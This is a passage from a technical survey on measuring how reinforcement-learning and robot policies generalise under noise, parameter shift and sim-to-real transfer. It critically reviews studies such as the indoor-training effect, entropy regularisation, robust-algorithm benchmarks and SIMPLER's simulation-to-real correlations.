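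*Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) bases a training method, SPOTA, on a similar comparison. SPOTA trains a candidate policy on a set of randomly drawn simulators. It then trains several reference policies on newly drawn simulators, starting each from the candidate's weights. It compares these policies with the candidate using the same starting states and sensor noise. If an upper confidence limit on the average difference is above a chosen threshold, SPOTA repeats the process with more simulators.

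Some of SPOTA's references also score lower than the candidate. SPOTA then replaces them with a reference that does better in the same simulator, or sets the difference to zero if every reference is worse. This is sensible for a stopping rule, which should err towards more training, but it would bias a test report. If two policies are equally good and the standard error of their difference is 183 points, as for parameter shift in the table above, replacing negative differences with zero produces an average apparent loss of 73 points. Testers should report negative values as they are.

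A reference policy can also look too good if, as in SPOTA, it is compared with the candidate in the simulators on which the reference trained. The paper illustrates this with a catapult whose operator must choose how far to stretch the spring without knowing whether the catapult is on Mars or Venus. The aim is to keep the expected flight as low as possible. With 30 random draws, the candidate appeared to be 4.97 metres worse than the best policy, but the true difference was 4.23 metres. Testing both policies on new draws avoids this bias.

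Starting the reference from the tested policy's weights makes it less likely to end up worse than that policy, but it may also keep that policy's behaviour. It is safer to train a second reference from scratch, use whichever of the two does better, and then measure its return on new episodes.

For parameter shift, the tester must also decide whether the reference policy can be trained specifically for the shifted value. A specialist trained only on a body 20 per cent heavier is in effect given the mass in advance, while a policy trained on a range of masses is not. Suppose specialists score 3,200 with a light body and 2,800 with a heavy one, while the best all-round policy scores 2,900 and 2,500. The 300-point difference comes from having the mass in advance, but a tester who used specialists as references would count it as poor generalisation.

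Training reference policies takes a lot of compute. Chen and colleagues' Hopper tests, described earlier, have 24 shifted settings and five training seeds, so references for all of them would need 120 training runs. At a million steps each, those runs would take at least 50 times as many steps as the tests themselves. A tester can avoid most of this computation by training references only for the settings where the cause of the drop matters.

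### Where training with noise helps and where it fails

Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison on all five of their tasks, using AUC as the score. The table compares ordinary PPO with PPO trained on the same general kind of perturbation as the test:

| Task | Observation noise: ordinary PPO | Observation noise: trained with it | Parameter shift: ordinary PPO | Parameter shift: trained with it |
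|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted Pendulum | 130 | 54 | 942 | 999 |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | 923 | 161 | 7,014 | 8,174 |
| Hopper | 593 | 582 | 1,640 | 1,940 |
| Walker2d | 966 | 1,456 | 2,114 | 2,233 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,030 | 1,787 | 1,871 | 3,748 |

Training with observation noise raised the score on Walker2d and HalfCheetah, made almost no difference on Hopper, and lowered it sharply on both pendulums. Training on varied physics raised the average on every task, but only the gains on HalfCheetah and Inverted Double Pendulum are significant by Welch's test.

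The pendulum results look like failures to learn. On Inverted Double Pendulum, the policy trained with observation noise also scored only 313 under transition noise, compared with 7,495 for ordinary PPO. Zhao and colleagues warn that training with noise, especially observation noise, can make learning fail on some tasks. Using such a policy as a reference would make the task seem far harder than it is.

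The transition-noise results for Hopper and HalfCheetah are not safe to use, because Zhao and colleagues report identical scores for the two robots: 1,935.8 ± 428.4 after training on varied physics and 1,164.9 ± 804.3 after training with observation noise. This is almost certainly a copying error. The numbers are close to Hopper's parameter-shift scores, so the HalfCheetah entries are probably the wrong ones, but this can't be confirmed from the published table.

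Training on one perturbation can also improve performance under another. On Walker2d, training with observation noise raised the AUC under action noise from 846 to 2,078. A policy that has learned not to react sharply to each reading may also recover more smoothly when noise alters its actions. The best available reference for action noise may therefore be a policy trained with a different perturbation.

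Glossop and colleagues found less benefit from noisy training on their cart-pole. They trained PPO and RAP, the algorithm with a population of adversaries, at several levels of white noise for a million steps, then tested every policy at every level. Policies trained without noise usually did best, even in noisy tests. The results depended on where the noise entered:

- With noisy forces on the pole, performance fell gradually as training noise increased. Policies trained at high noise levels improved slightly when the test noise was also high.
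- With action noise, training noise made little difference except at certain high levels, where performance collapsed.
- With observation noise, performance fell to almost zero as soon as training included any noise.

Glossop and colleagues trained PPO with noisy forces for up to two million steps to check whether the noise-trained policies only needed more training. These policies still got worse, and their small benefit at high test noise shrank. Glossop and colleagues suggest that the agents fail to learn two systems at once, the cart-pole and the noise.

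The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Zhao and colleagues also found that observation noise ruined training on their balancing tasks, and their clearest gains came from Walker2d and HalfCheetah. A balancing agent has to learn from small changes in tilt, which noise can easily hide. It also gets little practice if every early episode ends in a quick fall.

Glossop and colleagues' supplement contains stronger evidence for varied training. They trained PPO on cart-poles with randomised lengths and masses and compared it with ordinary PPO. The scores are root-mean-square errors, so lower is better:

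| Test | Ordinary PPO | PPO with the widest randomisation |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.179 | 0.276 |
| Pole length and both masses × 1.5 | 17.3 | 0.181 |
| Pole length and both masses × 8 | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Observation and action noise together | 2.5 | 0.35 |
| Random force on the pole | 20.6 | 1.5 |

The second row shows the clearest case of poor generalisation in these studies. The randomised policy controls the larger cart-pole about as accurately as ordinary PPO controls the nominal one. Almost all of the rise in ordinary PPO's error, from 0.179 to 17.3, was therefore avoidable. At eight times the nominal values, the randomised policy also has a large error, so the test can't show whether any policy could do well.

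Agents may learn more easily with randomised bodies than with white noise because each body behaves consistently within an episode. The agent can still connect its commands with their results, whereas noise at every step can make a good command look bad.

### The Indoor-Training Effect

*The Indoor-Training Effect* (Bono, Madan and colleagues, 2025) studied cases in which agents trained without noise beat agents trained in the noisy test environment. The name comes from tennis, where a player may learn the strokes faster indoors, without wind, and so play better outdoors.

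They rebuilt three Atari games, Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout, on small grids so that a program could list every reachable state and the probability of every move between states. They then added a random number δ to each probability and rescaled the results to sum to one:

new probability = (|S| × p + δ) / (|S| + sum of all δ),

where p is the original probability and |S| is the number of states. They drew δ from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 for low noise or 0.5 for high noise. This makes some impossible moves possible, such as a ghost jumping across the board.

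The formula can also give an impossible move a negative probability, and the paper doesn't explain how the program handles negative values. If the program sets them to zero, about 4 per cent of moves lead to a normally impossible state at low noise and 17 per cent at high noise. The experimenters redrew δ before each game, so the altered probabilities stayed fixed throughout that game. In that respect, the test resembles a parameter shift more than it resembles Zhao and colleagues' transition noise.

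One group of agents trained on the clean game and the other on the noisy game, and both then played the noisy game. Most of the agents used Q-learning or SARSA, two simple algorithms that keep a table of the estimated value of every action in every state. Each result is an average over 500 agents, which each trained for 1,000 episodes and played ten test episodes after every ten training episodes. Bono and colleagues built 60 game variants: 33 of Pac-Man, 18 of Pong and nine of Breakout.

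The clean-trained agents scored higher in many of these comparisons (p < 0.001), with both algorithms and at both noise levels, but not in all of them. There were exceptions, such as one Pac-Man grid where the noise-trained agents finished ahead. Bono and colleagues present the rewards as learning curves without a table of differences, and the p-values are a poor guide to how large the differences are. With 500 agents in each group, a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation is enough to give p < 0.001.

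The effect also appeared under changes to movement rules, such as teleporting ghosts in Pac-Man and a computer paddle that follows the ball in Pong. According to MIT News' *New training approach could help AI agents perform better in uncertain conditions*, it persisted when ghosts went up and down more often than left and right but otherwise moved normally. For Pong, the paper's text and figure caption differ on which paddle the agents trained against, so the direction of that transfer is unclear.

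Bono and colleagues recorded which combinations of state and action agents tried when trained with and without noise. The clean-trained agents tended to match or beat the noise-trained ones when both groups had explored much the same combinations, but the noise-trained agents tended to do better when the groups had explored different ones. This makes sense if clean training teaches the basic game more efficiently but leaves an agent unprepared for situations that only occur with noise.

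The printed correlations don't fit this account. Bono and colleagues define the reward gap as the clean-trained agents' reward minus the noise-trained agents' reward. They report that this gap correlates with the difference in exploration at +0.43 for Pac-Man and +0.26 for Pong. Positive values would mean that clean training does better when exploration differs more, which is the opposite of their conclusion. Most likely, they defined the gap the wrong way round. Even then, differences in exploration would account for only about 18 per cent of the variance in the ranked reward gaps for Pac-Man and 7 per cent for Pong.

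The learning rate may also contribute. Bono and colleagues set it to 0.05, so each new experience moves an estimate 5 per cent of the way towards the latest result. At this constant rate, if the results for an action vary with a standard deviation of 100 points, its estimated value keeps fluctuating by about 16 points however long training lasts. An agent choosing between two such actions whose true values differ by 10 points would prefer the worse one about a third of the time. Extra noise in training makes these errors larger, and a learning curve can level off even though the agent has not found the best policy. Repeating the experiment with a learning rate that shrinks over time would test this explanation.

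The effect is consistent with the idea behind reference policies. No policy can do better in the noisy game than the best policy for that game, so a noise-trained agent that is outperformed there by another agent has not learned the best policy. The experiments show how often this can happen, even in games small enough to list every state.

It is less clear how far the effect extends. Bono and colleagues found consistent results on Pac-Man using 50 agents, 10,000 training episodes and a deep Q-network, which replaces the table with a neural network. They did not test continuous control or real robots. In *The Indoor-Training Effect* (2025), a video from CBMM, an MIT research centre, Madan acknowledges that the team does not yet have a way to design training environments that exploit the effect.

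### The same comparison with language-model agents

Zhou, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *ENVS*, made a similar comparison with an agent that operates a computer from screenshots. They tested it on 300 desktop tasks, with and without interruptions such as pop-ups and changes of window. The agent had eight attempts at each task and passed if at least one succeeded. They trained it either by reinforcement learning or by their own method, ENVS, which searches for successful sequences of actions and then teaches the agent to imitate them. The success rates, in per cent, were:

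| Training | Tested without interruptions | Tested with interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, without interruptions | 26.7 | 23.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, with interruptions | 22.3 | 21.7 |
| ENVS, without interruptions | 30.3 | 28.3 |
| ENVS, with interruptions | 29.0 | 29.0 |

For reinforcement learning, the three-point drop splits into 5.0 points for a harder task and −2.0 for poor generalisation, the same pattern as parameter shift on Walker2d. The ENVS agent trained with interruptions succeeded on 29.0 per cent of the interrupted tasks, so the reinforcement-learning reference, at 21.7 per cent, was at least 7.3 points below what was achievable. When the tested agent and the reference both use ENVS, the two-point drop splits into 1.3 points for a harder task and 0.7 for poor generalisation.

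These differences are small, since two percentage points is six tasks. The references are also imperfect because Zhou and colleagues tested only on types of interruption that they had kept out of training. Still, the comparison suggests that interruptions did much of their damage by disrupting reinforcement learning. ENVS keeps only successful attempts for training, so the agent does not learn the wrong thing from an attempt that an interruption ruined.

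How noise enters training may matter as much as whether it does. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) trained tool-using agents on ambiguous instructions and faulty tool results, and improved their performance both with and without such noise. Without the method's controls on how noise was injected, the agents did worse than agents trained with no noise.

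## Comparing algorithms by their scores under shift

Besides training with noise, researchers can seek a more robust policy by changing the network, the objective or the whole algorithm. They usually compare these options by training return, the average return an agent collects while it learns. Zhao and colleagues found that a high training return usually didn't go with good performance under shift.

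### Training return against test score

Zhao and colleagues compared seven variants of PPO. For each task and kind of perturbation, they correlated the variants' training returns with their test AUCs. A correlation near +1 would mean that training return predicts robustness well. A negative correlation means that variants with higher training returns tended to do worse under shift.

| Perturbation | Walker2d | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Inverted Pendulum | Double Pendulum |
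|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation noise | −0.760 | −0.203 | −0.946 | −0.132 | −0.033 |
| Action noise | −0.722 | −0.346 | −0.843 | −0.584 | −0.732 |
| Transition noise | −0.457 | −0.473 | −0.046 | −0.665 | +0.025 |
| Parameter shift | −0.424 | −0.415 | −0.477 | −0.630 | +0.324 |

Eighteen of the 20 correlations are negative. This is surprising because AUC increases with nominal skill as well as robustness, which should raise the correlations.

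But each correlation is calculated from only seven points, so it must be beyond about ±0.75 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Only three are: those for observation noise on Walker2d, and for observation and action noise on HalfCheetah. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 20 tests. After a Holm correction, only the correlation of −0.946 remains significant.

The signs of the correlations are stronger evidence than their individual values. If the 20 signs were independent coin flips, at least 18 would match only about once in 2,500 tries. But the four correlations in each column use the same seven training returns, so they aren't independent, and counting tasks is safer. The average correlation is negative on all five tasks, which would happen by chance one time in 32.

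Exploration may explain part of the effect, because random actions lower an agent's return during training. Ordinary PPO averaged 3,129 on Walker2d during training, but about 3,720 when Zhao and colleagues tested the finished policies in the same nominal environment. A variant that keeps its actions more random will have a lower training return even if its average action is just as good. Correlating the AUCs with the finished policies' nominal returns would remove this problem. The results support the claim that training return is an unreliable guide to robustness, but not the claim that a high return makes a policy fragile.

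The policy with the best nominal test score may not do best under shift. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies that follow instructions, FastWAM succeeded in 97.8 per cent of nominal episodes and π0.5 in 93.3 per cent. When the scene changed while the robot was working, π0.5 did better, succeeding in 73.8 per cent of episodes compared with 70.1 per cent for FastWAM.

Zhao and colleagues also tracked both scores during PPO's training on Walker2d. Training return and test AUC rose together at first. Later the AUC fell while the training return kept rising, so an earlier version of the policy was more robust than the final one. A tester can therefore save the policy at intervals and keep the version that does best under a set of perturbations. The tester must then use different perturbations to compute the final score, or it will be too high.

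### Smaller networks and other changes to PPO

Five of the PPO variants each change one or two things:

- The smaller network has 16 units in each of its two hidden layers instead of 64. On Walker2d this cuts the number of adjustable weights from about 5,700 to about 660.
- A structured control net (SCN) adds the output of a simple linear controller to that of a neural network. Zhao and colleagues tried it with both network sizes.
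- The entropy bonus rewards the policy for keeping its actions random.
- Adversarially robust policy learning (ARPL) alters the observations during training, pushing them in the direction that most increases the size of the policy's action.

The table compares their AUCs with those of ordinary PPO across the 20 combinations of task and perturbation. The average change is the mean of the 20 percentage changes.

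| Variant | Scores above PPO's | Average change | Walker2d, action noise | Double Pendulum, transition noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | – | – | 845.5 | 7,494.9 |
| Smaller network | 20 of 20 | +27% | 1,181.6 | 8,036.7 |
| SCN | 11 of 20 | +3% | 944.8 | 7,997.1 |
| Smaller SCN | 17 of 20 | +34% | 1,677.2 | 7,856.8 |
| Entropy bonus | 18 of 20 | +41% | 2,843.9 | 5,622.9 |
| ARPL | 7 of 20 | −18% | 862.4 | 3,147.3 |

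The entropy bonus has the highest average gain, but much of that comes from Walker2d, where it more than tripled the score under action noise. Without Walker2d, its average gain is 19 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for the smaller network. It also lowered the double pendulum's score under transition noise by a quarter. The Walker2d increase and the double pendulum decrease are both significant by Welch's test if the published spreads are standard deviations across the 12 seeds. The smaller network's gains are more modest but more consistent.

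The smaller network may have succeeded because it produces a smoother policy. Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025), in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, note that the product of the sizes of a network's layers is an upper limit on how sharply its output can respond to its input. A policy that responds less sharply turns sensor errors into smaller errors in its commands. Zhao and colleagues didn't measure this, so the explanation is untested for their policies.

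ARPL helped little even against observation noise, the kind of disturbance it trains with. It raised the Walker2d score under that noise only from 966 to 993, and it did worse than ordinary PPO in all eight pendulum tests. The altered observations may have stopped the pendulum agents from learning the task properly, as random sensor noise may also have done.

Regularising a network doesn't help against every shift. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Network Randomization*, trained agents on one level of CoinRun, a video game, and then changed only the background. Agents trained with ordinary PPO reached the coin in 34.6 per cent of the altered levels. Adding dropout, weight penalties or batch normalisation, which are standard methods for preventing overfitting, gave success rates between 25.3 and 34.1 per cent. Passing the training images through a network layer with repeatedly randomised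 weights, which changes their colours and textures, raised the success rate to 76.7 per cent. A smooth policy can still rely on the wrong feature of an image, and an agent learns to ignore the background only if the background varies during training.

### Why an entropy bonus can help

A policy's entropy is low if the policy nearly always takes the same action and high if it often takes different ones. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds α times this entropy to the reward at every step, where α sets the strength of the bonus.

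Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, trained a simulated arm to push a puck to a goal, then added a barrier. The policy from ordinary training used a single route and almost always ran into the barrier. The policy trained with an entropy bonus used many routes and often got past it.

They also prove a lower limit on the return of such a policy in the worst environment of a certain set:

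worst-case return ≥ T × exp( J(π; p, r̄) ).

Here T is the number of steps, p is the transition function used in training, and J is the expected reward plus entropy, with α = 1. The reward in J is a cautious substitute for the true reward r:

r̄ = (1/T) log r + entropy of the next state.

Training on r̄ therefore raises the lower bound on the worst-case return. This bound covers a larger set of altered environments when the policy is more random.

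The theorem covers fewer cases than its use in practice might suggest. It applies to training on r̄, but researchers usually train on r. The logarithm requires positive rewards, which rules out the Pendulum task. The proof assumes that the next state is random. In a simulator without noise, a heavier body leads to a next state that had no chance of occurring in training, so the theorem's measure of distance between the two environments becomes infinite. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly cover a Hopper with 20 per cent more mass. It covers changes to dynamics and rewards, but not faulty sensors. Eysenbach and Levine add that only fairly large values of α give robustness, and that the method may not be the best available.

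Their argument assumes that the policy acts randomly, but many testers use only its average or most likely action. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) covers that case in experiments with Pendulum and Hopper agents. The agents were trained without added noise at several bonus strengths, then tested with noise added to each policy's most likely action. Stronger bonuses lowered the return but made the policies better at avoiding failure. An agent that sometimes acts at random learns to avoid states where many actions lead to failure, and it continues to avoid them when the randomness is switched off.

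Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues trained ten PPO policies at each of five bonus levels to control two chaotic systems, then added noise to the observations. Robustness improved as the bonus increased up to a certain level. Above that level, it kept improving in one system but declined in the other.

The kind of randomness also matters. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that random actions protect against disturbances that depend on local information, while visiting a wide range of states protects against disturbances planned from the policy's whole route, such as an obstacle across its usual path. The puck example suggests that random actions can help with obstacles too, so the division probably isn't sharp in practice.

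### Training methods designed for robustness

**Domain randomisation** maximises the average return over its training range. It needs a simulator with adjustable physics and a sensible choice of range. Rare, difficult settings have little effect on the average, so EPOpt learns mainly from the worst episodes. EPOpt had mixed results in Packer and colleagues' benchmark.

**Adversarial forces** concentrate training on the policy's current weaknesses. In RARL, a second agent pushes the robot and receives the negative of the robot's reward, and the two agents take turns learning. In Chen and colleagues' Hopper runs, the adversary could apply up to 5 newtons to the foot. An adversary that is too strong can prevent the main agent from learning at all. Presumably to avoid this, Chen and colleagues started the adversary late on the maze and car-racing tasks and set its force to zero with a fixed probability.

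**Adversarial observations** work in the same way, but the second agent falsifies the sensor readings within a set limit. ATLA uses this scheme, and its extension, ATLA-SA, also penalises the policy if a small change in a reading would sharply change its action. ATLA-SA also gives the policy a memory of the last 100 steps so that it can detect a persistent error.

**Worst-case value updates** need no second agent. Many algorithms estimate the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The robust version assumes the least favourable transition function in a chosen set:

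Q(s, a) = r + γ × min over P of E[ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ].

Suppose a risky action leads to a state worth 100 with probability 0.9 and to one worth 20 otherwise, while a safe action always leads to a state worth 85. The risky action has the higher expected value, 92 against 85. If the uncertainty set allows the chance of the bad outcome to rise from 0.1 to 0.3, the risky action is worth only 76 in the worst case, and the robust update ranks the safe one higher. Too large a set makes the policy so cautious that it performs poorly everywhere.

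### How the robust algorithms compare

In RobustRLlib's main comparison, Chen and colleagues tested 6 standard and 14 robust algorithms under a total of 220 perturbations. Both groups' scores fell as the shifts grew. The robust group scored higher at every severity level, but its lead shrank from 10.3 points at the mildest to 5.1 at the harshest. Some narrowing is expected as policies approach complete failure, because low scores leave less room for differences.

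The size of the lead also depends on which algorithms are in each group. Six of the 14 robust algorithms learn online, by interacting with the environment, compared with two of the six standard ones. The rest learn offline, from a fixed dataset, and face a partly different set of tasks. If scores are generally higher on the online tests, the robust group gains an advantage from its composition alone. Chen and colleagues therefore also compare ten robust algorithms with the standard algorithms on which they are built:

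| Family of robust methods | Algorithms with a matched base | Gain over own base (95% interval) | Whole family's gain over all six standard algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, changed learning rule | 3 | +5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | +9.5 |
| Online, changed environment | 2 | +6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | +9.6 |
| Offline, changed learning rule | 1 | +3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | +2.9 |
| Offline, changed data | 1 | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | +7.6 |
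| Offline, generated futures | 3 | +2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | +9.8 |

The methods in the last row learn a model of the environment and train on futures it generates. They have the largest lead over the standard group, but their lead over IQL, the algorithm they build on, is only a quarter as large, so most of their advantage comes from starting with a strong learner.

The online results are harder to interpret because ATLA and ATLA-SA train for about 5 million steps, while PPO, which they build on, trains for 2 million. Chen and colleagues follow the budgets in the original ATLA paper, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the adversary from that of longer training. Longer training may not have helped, since PPO's robustness declined late in training on Walker2d. Running PPO for 5 million steps as well would separate the two effects.

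Chen and colleagues also conclude that the shift a method claims to address doesn't reliably predict where it does best. The evidence from the online methods on Hopper is mixed, because two methods led on their stated target but also, unexpectedly, on another shift. Domain-randomised SAC, which targets dynamics, also led on delays, and ATLA-SA, which targets observations, also led on actions. Among the offline methods, the leader varied with the source of shift. The best base algorithm also depends on the task. Methods that reuse old experience, such as SAC, generally did better at walking and running, while methods that learn only from recent experience, such as PPO, did better in a maze and at car racing.

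Gu and colleagues reached a different ranking in Robust-Gymnasium, where they compared ATLA with RSC and DBC on tasks in which a robot arm opens a door or lifts an object. RSC, which rewrites past experience to break misleading associations, had the steadiest rewards. The test suited RSC because the door's distance and the height of its handle changed together, as did the object's position and colour, whereas ATLA trains against false sensor readings. The disturbances were also present during training, so these results measure learning under disturbance more than transfer to new conditions. With PPO on HalfCheetah, Gu and colleagues compared noise present during training with noise added only afterwards, and the latter did more damage.

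For offline learning, Qiao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts*, provide a clear case of a nominal winner that loses under shift. Their method, DROCO, combines data from the target robot with data from a robot whose joints have a smaller range of movement. For the second dataset, it uses a form of worst-case update. They compared it with two earlier methods on HalfCheetah:

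| Method | Nominal score | Loss with slightly restricted joints | Loss with a slightly altered body | Loss under the strongest adversarial shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROCO | 67.4 | 19.3% | 42.1% | 37.9% |
| OTDF | 79.6 | over 50% | 62.4% | 73.6% |
| IGDF | 47.6 | over 50% | 78.9% | 84.0% |

With slightly restricted joints, DROCO still scored 54.4, while OTDF lost over half its score and fell below 40. The adversarial test moves the robot to the nearby state with the lowest estimated value, which somewhat favours DROCO because it trains on a similar calculation. The altered body is a fairer test, since none of the training data included it, and DROCO did best there too. The amount of data also mattered. When Qiao and colleagues gave IGDF only a tenth of the target data for Hopper, it lost a larger share of its score at every level of shift.

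Robust training often lowers nominal return, but the drop can be small and is not inevitable. *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) reports that worst-case training lowered the nominal return from 0.366 to between 0.33 and 0.35, but raised the return under a large shift in the dynamics from 0.037 to as much as 0.254. In *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a method that trains on unfavourable simulated futures matched or beat the other methods in the nominal environment on five MuJoCo tasks, and generally did so under altered physics as well. Its main weakness was on Inverted Pendulum with a much heavier cart, where most of the methods failed.

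### Scoring safety separately

A robot can complete its task under shifted conditions and still damage itself. Chen and colleagues tested a drawer task under 14 conditions outside the training ranges and allowed each episode a cost of up to 20 for violating joint limits. Two methods, SPiDR-PPO and domain-randomised PPO, succeeded in 99.6 per cent of episodes, but SPiDR-PPO stayed within this budget in 84 per cent of them and domain-randomised PPO never did.

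The difference follows from what each method was trained to do. Domain-randomised PPO maximises reward alone, so nothing discourages it from overusing the joints if that opens the drawer. SPiDR-PPO also trains on varied physics, but it solves a constrained problem:

maximise expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ d,

where d is the budget. It adds a penalty to the cost wherever simulators with different physics disagree about what will happen next, which steers the policy away from movements whose safety is uncertain.

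Subtracting the cost from the reward would hide differences in safety. A policy could make up for worn joints by opening the drawer faster, and two policies with the same total could differ greatly in safety. The average cost can also hide violations. If half the episodes have a cost of 0 and half have a cost of 40, the average meets a budget of 20 although half the episodes exceed it. The share of episodes within the budget shows this, but it treats a cost of 21 and a cost of 200 alike. A tester should therefore report the average cost, the share of episodes within the budget, and the share that both succeed and stay within the budget. For SPiDR-PPO, that last share is between 83.6 and 84 per cent.

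Safety signals can be noisy. Gu and colleagues trained two constrained methods, CRPO and PCRPO, on Walker2d and added noise to either the actions or the observed safety cost. CRPO's performance fell quickly, while PCRPO did better with the noise than without it. Like reward noise, noise in the observed cost can affect a policy only during training.

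## Whether simulated shifts predict performance on real machines

All the algorithm rankings so far come from simulators. An engineer who relies on them for a real robot wants to know which policy to choose, which disturbances to guard against, or how often the robot will fail.

Suppose a simulated walking robot keeps 90 per cent of its return when every part of its body is 20 per cent heavier. To conclude that the real robot can carry a load of that weight, an engineer has to assume that the test varied the right factor, over a realistic range and with a realistic pattern over time. A backpack violates the first assumption because it puts all the extra weight high on the body, a 40 per cent load violates the second because it is outside the tested range, and a half-full water tank violates the third because the weight shifts as the water sloshes.

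### Predicting which policy is best

Researchers can check such predictions by running the same policies in a simulator and on a robot. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early study by Kadian and colleagues, who scanned real rooms in 3D and compared navigation policies in the scans and in the rooms. Kadian and colleagues warned that policies trained in a simulator may exploit the simulator's errors.

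For robot arms, Li and colleagues built SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of real test scenes, and ran about 1,500 episodes. They compared how well six camera-guided policies on a Google robot picked up a drink can, moved one object near another, and opened and closed drawers. *MolmoSpaces*, *WorldComposer* and *RoboWorld*, all from 2026, made similar comparisons. *RoboWorld* simulates the robot's surroundings with a neural network.

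| Study | Comparison | Correlation of simulated and real scores |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 6 policies, 3 tasks | 0.924 on average |
| *MolmoSpaces* | picking up objects, against 752 real tasks | 0.96 |
| *WorldComposer* | 4 policies, 3 tasks | 0.91 |
| *RoboWorld* | 8 policies, against a leaderboard of real tests | 0.989 |

These correlations are high, but they come from small numbers of policies. With eight policies, a correlation of 0.989 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.94 to 0.998. Li and colleagues' correlation of 0.942 for the drawer task came from six policies, and its interval is about 0.55 to 0.99.

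A high correlation can also hide mistakes among the good policies. In one version of their test, Li and colleagues averaged each policy's success over simulators with different backgrounds, lighting, table textures and numbers of distracting objects. On the can task this version had a correlation of 0.96 with the real robot. Five of the six policies had these success rates, in per cent:

| Policy | Real robot | Randomised simulators |
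|---|---|---|
| RT-1, after 15% of its training | 92 | 81 |
| RT-2-X | 91 | 82 |
| RT-1, fully trained | 85 | 90 |
| RT-1-X | 76 | 49 |
| Octo-Base | 29 | 1 |

The simulators reversed the order of the best three policies. The correlation is still high because the weaker policies did worse in both simulation and real trials. With 75 real trials per policy, the differences among the best three could easily be due to chance, so neither ranking of them is reliable. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) also warns that the correlation becomes unstable when policies have similar real success rates.

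The drawer task produced a more serious error. The fully trained RT-1 succeeded in 87 per cent of real trials and RT-2-X in 48 per cent, but in the randomised simulators they succeeded in 32 and 35 per cent. An engineer relying on the simulators would have picked RT-2-X, the much weaker policy in real trials. The overall correlation between simulated and real success on this task was only 0.486.

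Li and colleagues got a much better figure, 0.942, by imitating the real scene instead of randomising it. They placed a photograph of the real background behind the simulated objects and copied real colours and textures onto the drawers and the robot. To score ranking errors, they compare each policy with the policies that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it. They take the largest difference in real success for each policy, then average these differences. In a test with three policies, the error was 0.087 with no matching and 0.050 with the background, drawers and robot all matched. Matching the background and drawers but not the robot raised it to 0.142, perhaps because the parts of the scene no longer looked consistent.

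It also mattered how closely the simulated arm moved like the real one. Li and colleagues adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints until the arm followed recorded movements of the real arm. On the can task, less accurate settings raised the ranking error from 0.031 to as much as 0.100. Averaging over many inaccurate simulators is therefore a poor substitute for using one that resembles the robot.

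Li and colleagues' policies learned from recordings of real robots, so they had no opportunity to exploit the simulator's errors. A policy trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator, such as a MuJoCo hopper, can learn to exploit those errors over millions of steps. Its simulated score is probably a less reliable guide to performance on a real machine than these correlations suggest.

### Predicting which shifts do harm

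A simulator that ranks policies correctly may still mispredict which changes harm their performance. Li and colleagues tested this with two RT-1 policies, one trained with artificially varied images and one without. They changed the background, lighting, distracting objects, table texture and camera position, both in simulation and on the real robot. In both, moving the camera and changing the table texture did the most harm, while lighting and distractors mattered less. New plain table colours lowered success by an average of 4 per cent on the robot and 2 per cent in simulation, and new patterned tables lowered it by 25 and 24 per cent.

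Li and colleagues also tested a prediction from simulation on hardware. In simulation, Octo-Base succeeded in 29.3 per cent of attempts with one colouring of the robot's arm and in none with another, whereas RT-1-X was less sensitive to the colouring. They then wrapped the real arm in different gift papers, and Octo-Base was again more sensitive than RT-1-X.

*REALM* (Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 800 pairs of real and simulated episodes across three models, seven tasks and five perturbations. Simulated and real progress on the tasks correlated strongly under every perturbation (p < 0.001). This is evidence that the simulator still works under altered conditions, but it doesn't show that the perturbations harm performance equally in both settings. Suppose three tasks have success rates of 90, 70 and 40 per cent, both in simulation and on the robot. If a heavier object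 lowers every simulated rate by 5 percentage points and every real rate by 20, the correlation stays at 1, but the simulator has predicted only a quarter of the real drop.

Comparing the drops themselves takes many real trials. *PolaRiS* (2025) used 20 real trials per policy in each of six environments. If a perturbation lowers success from 80 to 60 per cent, 20 trials in each condition give a 95 per cent interval of about ±28 points on the drop, which includes zero. Detecting that drop reliably would take about 80 trials per condition.

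The evidence is also weakest for the perturbations that most of the earlier simulated studies used. Li and colleagues' shifts on hardware were all visual, and Sedlacek and colleagues' were visual or required different movements. Neither team altered the robot's own mass, motor strength, delay or sensor noise. Li and colleagues did vary a can's mass and the friction of the gripper's fingers and the drawers, but only in simulation. These changes moved success rates by up to 15 per cent, and the correlation with real performance stayed high. This suggests that rough values are enough to rank policies on these tasks, but physical parameters matter far more for a hopping robot than for an arm that picks up a can.

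An engineer with a robot could fill much of this gap by applying the same perturbations to the robot and its simulation, then comparing how much performance drops in each. Control software can delay the robot's commands or add noise to its sensor readings, and the engineer can strap a known weight to its body.

### Placing measured values on the severity scale

An easier check is to measure the size of the disturbances on a real machine. In Chen and colleagues' hardware logs, the battery-inserting robot mentioned earlier had an 83-millisecond delay and a 0.020-radian command error. These correspond to the second of four severity levels, so the tests include both milder and harsher conditions than the real ones.

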